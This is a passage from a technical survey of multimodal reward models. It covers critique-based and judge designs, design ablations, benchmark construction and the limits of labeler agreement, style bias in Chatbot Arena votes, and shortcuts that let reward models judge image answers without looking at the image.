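In tests by Wang, Chris and colleagues on VL-RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward picked the better answer in 80.0% of the hallucination pairs, against 65.3% for IXC-2.5-Reward. On general questions, IXC-2.5-Reward did better, with 80.3% against 66.0%. Because the two models have such similar architectures, the difference most likely comes from their training data. Much of what both models learned also reflects GPT-4o's preferences, which are only a partial substitute for those of human labelers.

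### Writing a critique first

A scoring model makes no use of the reasons that labelers write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed the MM-RLHF reward model to learn from them. It keeps its output layer for text and gains a second one for scores. The first writes a critique $c$ of the answer, and the second scores the answer with the critique in view. The scoring loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one more input:

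$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w)-r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

The labelers' reasons were accurate but short, and training on them directly brought no significant improvement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand them, with strict instructions to add no new claims. During training, the scoring layer receives these expanded critiques instead of the model's own, which are poor early on. In use, the scoring layer receives only the model's own critiques, so an error in a critique can carry over into the score.

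### Judging pairs

A generative judge receives both answers at once and writes which is better. Developers can train it to predict the winning label as its next token, or let it reason first and train it by reinforcement learning. The second method doesn't need a separate reward model, because a program can compare the judge's verdict with the label.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, start from the observation that this training needs many labeled comparisons, which are plentiful for text and scarce for images. They train the judge in stages:

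1. The judge learns the output format from 40,000 text examples with written reasoning. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons, earning one point for the right format and one for the right verdict.
2. It practices on 20,000 image and video comparisons in which captions by GPT-5 replace the pictures. The researchers then sample several lines of reasoning per comparison, keep one that agrees with the majority verdict, and train the judge to produce it from the picture.
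3. It goes through reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with the real pictures and videos.

The resulting judge reached 75.9% accuracy on VL-RewardBench when it was built on a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. A scoring model trained on the same multimodal comparisons reached 64.3%, and a plain judge reached 66.6%. At 4 billion parameters, the plain judge did slightly worse than the scoring model (60.5% against 61.2%), so writing a verdict made little difference to accuracy by itself. Most of the gain came from the first stage, and accuracy fell to 68.8% without it. The scoring model was apparently not trained on the 400,000 text comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done with them.

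Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the designs on one dataset of about 200,000 pairs, using GPT-4o to write the reasoning for designs that needed it. The judge that reasons first is R1-Reward, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns show results on parts of Multimodal RewardBench, and all figures are pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Coding | Safety and bias |
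|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores directly | 75.6 | 64.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 |
| Writes a critique, then scores | 62.8 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 |
| Names the better answer | 73.1 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Reasons, then names it | 64.1 | 72.5 | 57.4 | 95.7 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 99.6 |

The critique model did worst on VL-RewardBench. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of GPT-4o's critiques, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original MM-RLHF model learned from critiques based on human reasons and scored only 50.2% there.

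They also suspected that the scoring model's weakness on coding and safety came from its training data rather than its design. Training it on a much larger mix that included text comparisons raised its accuracy on safety to 81.5%, but its accuracy on coding stayed at 50.3%, no better than guessing. The mix contained little coding, so a scoring model trained on suitable data might still catch up.

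### Scoring several answers in one pass

An ordinary scoring model processes the picture again for every answer. Yang and colleagues avoid this by placing the prompt and all N answers in one sequence, with a separator token between answers. They read a score from the last token of each answer and train the network to give the best answer the highest one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

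With two answers, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. For four answers about a video, the method was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring each answer separately. For images, it was about twice as fast, because an image takes up less of the sequence than a video does and the answers make up a larger share.

Joint scoring also lets the network compare the answers. On equal training data, it raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen, separate scoring did better on all three benchmarks that use pairs of answers about images, while joint scoring did better on videos and on sets of four answers.

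The drawback is that a score now depends on the other answers in the sequence. The network can use earlier answers when scoring each one, but not later answers, so it scores the first without any comparison. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to keep the network from favoring a position, but the same answer can still score differently when the other answers change.

### Which choices matter in a scoring model

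Zhang, Yang and colleagues went on to vary the parts of the scoring model one at a time, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The reward model's head used several layers instead of a single linear layer, in most cases separated by an activation function, a simple nonlinear step such as SiLU or Tanh.

| Head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.7 | 90.0 |
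| 2 layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Two layers with SiLU scored highest, but some of these differences are probably chance. Two linear layers with no activation between them can compute only what one linear layer can, yet they scored 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a difference of five pairs out of 170. Yang and colleagues also found two layers with SiLU best in their own model, at 64.8% against 64.0% for a linear head. A two-layer head adds little compute and may help a little.

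**The data.** Training on one dataset at a time produced much larger differences.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 78.7 | 95.5 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward's data (images) | 200,000 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 89.4 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 72.4 |
| MMIF (images) | 22,000 | 43.2 | – | 64.9 |
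| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 80.0 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 82.3 |
| SHP (text) | 348,000 | 35.9 | – | 68.2 |

The size of a preference dataset is a poor guide to how well a reward model trained on it will perform. SHP has 348,000 pairs, and the model trained on it did worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench. Ultra-Hard contains only the pairs with the largest quality gaps, about a fifth of a 300,000-pair set. The model trained on it did almost as well on these two benchmarks as the model trained on the full set.

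A model whose reward training used only text comparisons picked the better answer about a picture or video 82.3% of the time on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, well ahead of the model trained on MMPR's 2 million image comparisons. Text comparisons contain a lot of mathematics and safety material, and judgment on those subjects evidently carries over to questions with images. The ability to detect hallucinations carries over poorly, since the text-trained models stayed around 60% accuracy on pairs that test it, while models trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR exceeded 90%.

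Adding image comparisons to text ones did not improve results on text benchmarks, and language models without vision judged text better than vision-language models trained on the same data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for text-only prompts. Their final model, BaseReward, was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven of the datasets.

**The backbone.** The choice of backbone mattered too, and a larger one was not always better.

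| Backbone | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 67.0 | 77.8 | 52.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 73.8 | 83.0 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8 | 83.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.1 | 91.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8 | 93.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.8 | 92.9 | 70.5 |

InternVL3 improved a great deal from 1 to 2 billion parameters but hardly at all from 2 to 8 billion. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model by eight points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but had no lead on Multimodal RewardBench. A Qwen model wrote some of the answers in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, so familiarity with its style may explain part of the lead there.

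**Ensembles.** Averaging the scores of a Qwen-based and an InternVL-based reward model raised mean accuracy over the three benchmarks to 82.6%, from 81.0% for the better of the two alone. The scores can be averaged because the Bradley-Terry loss gives them the same unit, and any difference in their zero points cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Weighting the models by their accuracy on held-out pairs gave only 81.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench, the Qwen-based model alone did better than the plain average.

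### Cost, accuracy and explanations

Scoring models need less computation than critique models or judges that compare pairs. If a training algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt, a scoring model reads the eight answers and writes nothing, while a critique model has to write eight critiques. A judge that compares pairs has 28 pairs to compare, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran R1-Reward on all 56 and added up each answer's results to get its reward, and training spent much of its time waiting for its judgments. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model trained against BaseReward, a scoring model, did better on seven of nine measures than one trained against R1-Reward, though mostly by about a point or less.

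Which reward model is more accurate depends on the benchmark. BaseReward scores 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for R1-Reward, but on Multimodal RewardBench it scores 72.8%, compared with 82.2% for R1-Reward. The 4-billion-parameter joint scorer from Yang and colleagues does about as well as BaseReward on both, with less than a sixth of the training pairs. General-purpose models can also judge responses without any reward training. In tests by Wang, Huo and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, higher than every trained reward model they tested, but 73.4% on VL-RewardBench, lower than their own 8-billion-parameter judge.

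Only the designs that write text explain their judgments. Zang and colleagues used low scores from IXC-2.5-Reward to find faulty training examples, such as empty answers and questions that didn't match the picture, but human experts had to identify the fault in each one. A critique or a judge's reasoning could point to the fault directly, but these explanations need checking. Reinforcement learning in MSRL rewards the format and the final verdict, and with only two answers to choose from, a judge can pick the right one for a wrong reason and still receive full reward.

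## Measuring how well the scores match labelers and users

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the human-preferred answer higher. No reward model can reach 100% on ordinary labels, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often labelers agreed with one another and how accurately reward models predicted their choices. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Held-out labelers, who supplied none of it, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. To test the reward models, the researchers split the training labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group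 left out with 69.6% accuracy.

The reward models scored only 2.8 points lower on labelers whose data they had not been trained on, so most of what they had learned was common to the whole team. But the researchers had screened that team, and predicting another member's preferences is easier than predicting those of the product's users.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose a fraction $q$ of labelers would choose the more popular answer in a pair. Two random labelers agree if both choose it or both choose the other one, which happens with probability

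$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A perfect reward model always gives the more popular answer the higher score, so it matches a single labeler's choice with probability $q$, the share of labelers who prefer that answer. The measured agreement of 72.6% is the average over all pairs of $a$, the agreement rate on a single pair, and many mixtures of easy and hard pairs would produce the same average.

If every pair is equally contested, $a$ is 0.726 for all of them, and solving for $q$ gives

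$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2} = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.452}}{2} = 0.836$$

If labelers agree with each other 72.6% of the time and the majority is the same size on every pair, a perfect reward model would match 83.6% of the labels. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 45.2% of pairs must be unanimous, because labelers agree half the time on the others. A perfect reward model would then match all the labels on the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, or 72.6% in total. Every other mixture gives a ceiling between these two figures.

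The InstructGPT reward models, at 72.4%, could therefore have been almost perfect or 11 points short. Several labels per pair would show which, but most pairs had only one. Whatever the mixture, the reward models predicted the labelers about as well as the labelers predicted each other, since one labeler's choice predicts a colleague's 72.6% of the time.

The calculation assumes that labelers choose independently, that they never declare a tie, and that both figures come from the same kind of pairs. If the researchers measured agreement on harder pairs than they used to measure accuracy, the true ceiling is higher than the calculated one. Shared instructions are compatible with independence, but they raise the ceiling without bringing the labels closer to what users want. If all labelers follow a guide that favors cautious answers, they will agree more, and their choices will be easier for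 a reward model to predict.

Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of text answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so 50% isn't the chance level. Still, a reward model can't reliably predict a choice that the same person wouldn't repeat.

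### Three public benchmarks

Developers hold out different comparisons for testing, so researchers use shared benchmarks to compare reward models. Three benchmarks now dominate work on images, and their creators selected the comparison pairs in very different ways.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to challenge strong judges. They took pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. Graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs with two wrong answers, and pairs of correct answers that differed only in style, which left 932. Another 318 pairs contain answers to mathematics and university-level questions. GPT-4o drafted their labels, and the students checked them against the known answers.

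Because of this selection, a model that scores below 50% on VL-RewardBench might still do well on ordinary pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for filtering, scored 28.3% on the finished benchmark, and even the 72-billion-parameter version scored 39.5%. A low score shows that a model makes the same mistakes as the small models used for filtering. Some of the reward models in the previous section that scored below 50% on this benchmark may therefore be better than their scores suggest.

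Li, Wei and colleagues drew the hallucination pairs, about 60% of the benchmark, from the POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V datasets. A reward model trained on RLAIF-V has therefore learned from similar pairs and, unless its developers removed the overlap, from some of the test pairs themselves. This may explain part of the 92% accuracy on hallucination pairs reported earlier for a model trained on RLAIF-V alone.

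The three parts of the benchmark differ in size, so the averaging method can change the result. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 73.0% for Skywork-VL Reward and 66.2% for IXC-2.5-Reward over all pairs. When each part has equal weight, the two models score almost the same, at 68.8% and 68.6%.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 5,211 pairs of answers spanning general requests, specialist knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and short factual questions. Only 654 pairs test preference alone, because both answers are correct or both are incorrect. In the rest, one answer is correct or safe and the other isn't. A high score therefore mostly shows that a judge can recognize correct answers, which is only part of what labelers and users care about.

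The labels for 2,790 of the pairs came from existing answer keys. For the rest, Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts at $250 an hour and had three of them judge each item. In pilot tests, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore doubtful details, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers dropped comparisons that ended in a tie or a three-way split.

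In early 2025, the best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. On the 654 pairs that test preference alone, no judge exceeded 69%. For licensing reasons, the public version omits 500 pairs based on hateful memes. Without them, GPT-4o's score would be 72.8%, so small differences between scores in different papers may come from the version used.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) shifts the focus mainly to systems that produce images. Three of its four tasks involve judging such output: generated pictures in one, edited pictures in another, and mixtures of pictures and text in the third. The fourth task covers reasoning about pictures, and its answers are mostly text, though some include drawings. Each task has 1,000 pairs.

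For the three image tasks, Hu and colleagues first had nine AI judges assess every pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed pairs whose ratings varied widely, averaged near the middle of the scale, or produced a tied vote. About half of the 5,900 rated pairs remained. For the reasoning task, a preferred answer had to be correct, and all three annotators had to find its reasoning free of major errors.

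| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,250 | 5,211 | 4,000 |
| Who set the labels | source datasets and GPT-4o, checked by graduate students | paid experts, existing answer keys | paid annotators, three per item |
| Easy pairs removed | any that one of four small models judged correctly | questions that a model always or never answered correctly | any on which nine AI judges almost all agreed |
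| GPT-4o's accuracy | 65.4% | 71.5% | 59.7% |

The filters for easy pairs applied only to parts of each benchmark. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on the four tasks and averaged 76.3%, while human agreement was above 90%. The reasoning questions with one picture and text-only answers are more relevant to models that write text. On those questions, GPT-5 picked the better answer 83.8% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 69.9% of the time. UnifiedReward, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on human preferences, scored 55.1%, barely above its base model's 53.7%.

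### Newer models and small margins

Judges have improved considerably on the two older benchmarks. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and scoring reward models on the same pairs. The figures are accuracy in percent, and an asterisk marks results where the researchers suspect that the model trained on the test material.

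| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5* | 88.8* |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.6 | 69.1 |

The general-purpose models lead clearly on Multimodal RewardBench, which emphasizes correctness. On VL-RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward, with 7 billion parameters, scores within a point of Claude 4.6 Opus. The suspicion about Gemini is plausible but unproven. Wang, Huo and colleagues measured 73.4% on VL-RewardBench for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The new release, a different prompt or contamination could each account for part of the 13-point difference.

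In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge that describes the pictures, lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, and then assigns scores. The judge is smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, using 3 billion parameters per token, but it scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 0.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

A lead of that size could be chance. If a judge is right about a fraction $p$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

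$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 points for 4,000 pairs, 1.2 points for the 1,247 pairs in the released VL-RewardBench, and 3.3 points for the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.2% on VL-RewardBench for a trained generative judge, which is 1.4 points, or about 18 pairs, ahead of its closest competitor. Comparing two judges on the same pairs can be somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, because both tend to get the same easy pairs right, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence that one judge is better.

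In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give such uncertainties for a reward model they trained without human preferences. They froze Qwen3-VL and trained a linear head on one of its middle layers to score web captions higher than corrupted copies, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. They used labeled comparisons only to choose the layer. The version built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, or 3.6 standard errors. On Multimodal RewardBench, the two scored so closely that separating them would take 13 times as many pairs.

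A network that had learned only to tell original captions from corrupted ones matched GPT-4o at predicting the preferred answers in these benchmarks, because most of those answers are simply the accurate ones. Good benchmark scores are therefore a reason to trust a reward model to detect errors, but they don't show that it has learned which of two accurate answers people would rather read.

### Why human scores differ between datasets

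Human agreement was 72.6% for InstructGPT and 95.6% for the three image tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2. That benchmark removed the pairs on which its annotators disagreed, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that they judged more carefully.

Keeping only the pairs on which labelers agree raises measured agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset are clear, so 95% of people choose the same answer, and half are contested, with a 60–40 split. Two random people would agree on 90.5% of the clear pairs and 52% of the contested ones, or 71% overall. If three people label every pair and only the unanimous pairs are kept, 86% of the clear pairs remain but only 28% of the contested ones. Two new people would agree on 81% of the remaining pairs, ten points more than before.

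Reusing the original three labels to measure agreement would inflate the figure further, to 100% in this example, because the researchers kept only pairs whose labels all matched. Hu and colleagues used a looser filter than unanimity, but their 95.6% is also the annotators' agreement on only the pairs that passed the filter.

They also removed pairs that AI judges found easy. This lowers the AI score, while the other filter raises the human score, so part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's 76% and the human score comes from how the pairs were selected. The rest of the gap could still be large. In the reasoning task, for instance, the preferred answer is known to be correct, so a judge that rejects it is wrong.

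For the same reason, 76% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 isn't better than the 72.4% of the InstructGPT reward models. The InstructGPT figure may have been close to the highest possible accuracy, while a perfect judge could score well above 90% on the filtered pairs. Accuracies can be compared only when reward models are tested on the same pairs with the same labels.

### From labelers to users

None of the InstructGPT figures measures agreement with users, whose intentions the labelers had to guess. Even in the final evaluation, which used prompts from new customers, labelers judged the answers.

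Users know what they wanted, but they aren't always better judges than paid experts. Someone who uploads a photo of a homework problem may be asking because they can't solve it, so they might vote for a confident wrong solution. An expert can check the solution but has to guess whether the user wanted a hint, a full derivation or just the result.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects users' judgments. A visitor enters a question, with or without a picture, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 30,000 of these comparisons involving images. They came from 14,031 users and covered 17 models between February and September 2024. The users are not typical of the public. Judging by their languages and questions, Chou and colleagues think that most live in North America, Europe or East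 Asia and work in technical fields.

Three doctoral students, serving as experts, labeled 100 of the battles for comparison with the users' choices. With ties excluded, the students agreed with the users 72% of the time and with each other 77% of the time. Counting ties lowers these figures to 56% and 59%, so agreement figures depend heavily on how ties are treated. A sample of 100 battles is too small to establish a five-point difference, so users may agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other.

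Yu and colleagues tested their judges on 1,200 VisionArena votes, again without ties. Claude 4.6 Opus predicted 78.8% of the votes, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.3%, GPT-5.4 74.3% and Skywork-VL Reward 71.7%. The first three scores exceed the students' 72% agreement with users, although the battles were different. IXC-2.5-Reward reached 86.3%, but the researchers suspect that it was trained on the same votes. Their suspicion is more plausible because the score is close to 87%, the upper limit that the formula above gives for an agreement rate of 77%.

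Better results on the labeled benchmarks do not bring an equal improvement in predicting user votes. Yu and colleagues wrote a checklist of what a good answer to each question must contain and gave it to the judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The judge's accuracy rose by 8.0 points on VL-RewardBench and 6.2 points on Multimodal RewardBench, but by only 1.4 points on the VisionArena votes. A checklist helps a judge find errors and omissions, but users seem to vote on other things as well, or to miss some of the errors.

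For text too, a judge's measured agreement with humans depends on which humans the researchers asked. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had compared the same answers. Even where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Three AI judges all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

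### How style sways the votes

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, except that each AI model, rather than each answer, gets a strength. Chou and colleagues extended it to measure the influence of style. If models A and B have strengths $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the probability that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

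Here $z$ is a normalized difference in a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the weight that users give it. The fit estimates $\gamma$ together with the strengths, so the strengths no longer include credit for long answers.

Length had much more influence than headings, lists or bold type. Its weight was 0.27 across all questions and 0.46 for requests to describe a picture. Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length on the normalized scale would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% overall, and to 61% for descriptions. Most models could identify the main contents of a picture, and users rarely marked both descriptions as bad, so style may have decided many of the votes on descriptions.

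After the ranking was adjusted for style, InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which wrote unusually long answers, fell, and Claude 3 Haiku, which wrote shorter ones, rose. A longer description can mention more of what is in the picture, and the formula cannot separate useful detail from padding, so the weight for length doesn't prove that users were superficial. Chou and colleagues caution that the votes measure preference, not factual accuracy.

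A reward model trained on these votes can learn the same preference. Labelers can share that preference, but developers can tell them to penalize unsupported detail, as Sun and colleagues did for LLaVA-RLHF. Developers have no such control over website visitors.

### Criticism of arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that the rules favored large companies. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value, so selection alone can raise a model's ranking. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

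They also found that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become much better at answering arena users' questions in ways they like, but this improvement may not carry over to other settings.

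Hiding a bad result distorts the ranking, but every vote still records a real person's choice between two answers. The uneven sampling matters more for a reward model, because most of the answers in its training data then come from a few companies' models.

A ranking can depend on very few votes even when no one has manipulated it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a method for finding the votes whose removal would change the order most, and recommends running it before publishing a leaderboard. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) covers seven datasets, including Vision Arena, and concludes that a small set of expert judgments was substantially more robust than the crowdsourced platforms.

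The top models' scores are often too close to rank them reliably. On February 6, 2026, the Vision Arena leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 94 models and 654,886 votes. The two leading models scored 1289 and 1277, each with a margin of error of 9 points. On Arena's scale, a 12-point difference means the stronger model should win 51.7% of the votes between them.

### Why ranking models is easier than judging answers

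A reward model can rank AI models well even if it often misjudges single answers. Suppose that users prefer model A to model B in a fraction $w$ of battles, and that a reward model picks the user's choice with accuracy $r$, with errors that fall at random. It then picks A in a fraction

$$\hat{w} = r\,w + (1-r)(1-w)$$

With $w = 0.55$ and $r = 0.7$, this gives 0.52. The reward model shrinks A's lead from five points to two, but A is still ahead. Over 10,000 battles, the standard error is half a point, so the measured lead is four standard errors from an even result. Actual user votes would give the same certainty after about 1,600 battles. Reward model votes cost very little, so needing six times as many adds little expense.

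Arena applied this idea in 2026 with AutoEval, which estimates a new model's place on the leaderboard before enough people have voted. A scoring reward model, trained on millions of user votes, stands in for the voters:

1. Arena samples real prompts and the answers that other models gave in live battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other.
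4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on the other models and computes the ranking as usual.

To test the reward model, Arena trained it on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to more than 40 models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval also identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, though this includes pairs that were much further apart. Using only later models was a good precaution because the reward model could not have learned their live results. But Arena sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that its automatic scores work.

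AutoEval covers questions about images, but Arena does not give a separate correlation for them. The closest image-specific evidence is older and uses a generative judge. Chou and colleagues selected 500 user prompts about images and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The resulting ranking of 16 models had a 97.3% correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking in October 2024. By a stricter measure, about 6 of the 120 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The models also ranged from weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among close competitors.

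This arithmetic works only for random errors. Suppose the reward model also gives long answers higher scores and model B writes long answers, which lowers A's share by another five points, from 52% to 47%. After 10,000 battles, A would be six standard errors below 50%, even though users prefer it. More battles would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Jha's study shows that such shifts also occur between groups of people. Crowdworkers and experts disagreed on single items but ranked the six AI models in the dataset identically. Yet switching from one group to the other moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same partly because the models were far enough apart. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the position of at least one model in 86% of rankings with ten models, and in almost all rankings with twenty.

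Comparing AutoEval with live votes cannot reveal a bias that the reward model shares with users. If both favor long answers, their rankings will correlate highly even if the extra sentences describe nothing in the picture.

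## Where the scores are least reliable

A reward model can agree with labelers on most pairs without using the picture. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be phrased in similar ways, the model can learn to reward the phrasing. This shortcut also works on new pairs from the same dataset, so ordinary held-out tests don't reveal it.

### Predicting preferences without the picture

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for these shortcuts in three preference datasets: VLFeedback (AI labels), POVID (invented details added to good answers) and RLHF-V (human corrections). For each dataset, they trained two scoring reward models built on InternVL2-8B, one with the images and one without. They tested each model with and without images on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The figures are pairwise accuracy in percent.

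| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The models in the last row were never given pictures, yet they scored only 1.2 points lower on average than those in the first row. The second row is more worrying because those models were trained with pictures throughout, but removing the pictures at test time lowered their scores by only 2.8 points.

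High accuracy without the image isn't a fault in itself. An answer that ignores the question or contradicts itself is worse whatever the photo shows. But a model that had learned to recognize such flaws should also do well on other datasets that favor accurate and helpful answers. These models, all trained and tested with images, often did not:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
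|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap, because a model trained on 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on the full set.

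Accuracy could also fall because the datasets apply different standards. To isolate the shortcuts, Li, Wen and colleagues split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether each text-only model judged them correctly. The matching model with images was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some gap is expected because certain pairs are hard for any network, but one this large suggests that the two models rely on largely the same cues.

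Length is one cue that can help a model pick the preferred answer without looking at the image. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers learned from RLHF-V would be wrong on most of POVID. Text-only models lost little accuracy on test sets balanced for length, so length isn't the only cue. POVID's invented details are often irrelevant to the question, and a model can learn to penalize irrelevant details without checking whether they are true. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, the models with and without images failed to prefer the correct one.

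Many of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs come from POVID and RLHF-V. A reward model trained on those datasets might score well on those pairs by recognizing edited text. Running the benchmark without its images would show how much of a score comes from wording.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the picture

Removing every shortcut from a dataset is impractical because people may not notice them all. Li, Wen and colleagues instead change how much each pair counts during training. They train two copies of the same network side by side, a main model that receives the images and a text-only twin that doesn't. They then multiply the main model's loss on each pair by a weight:

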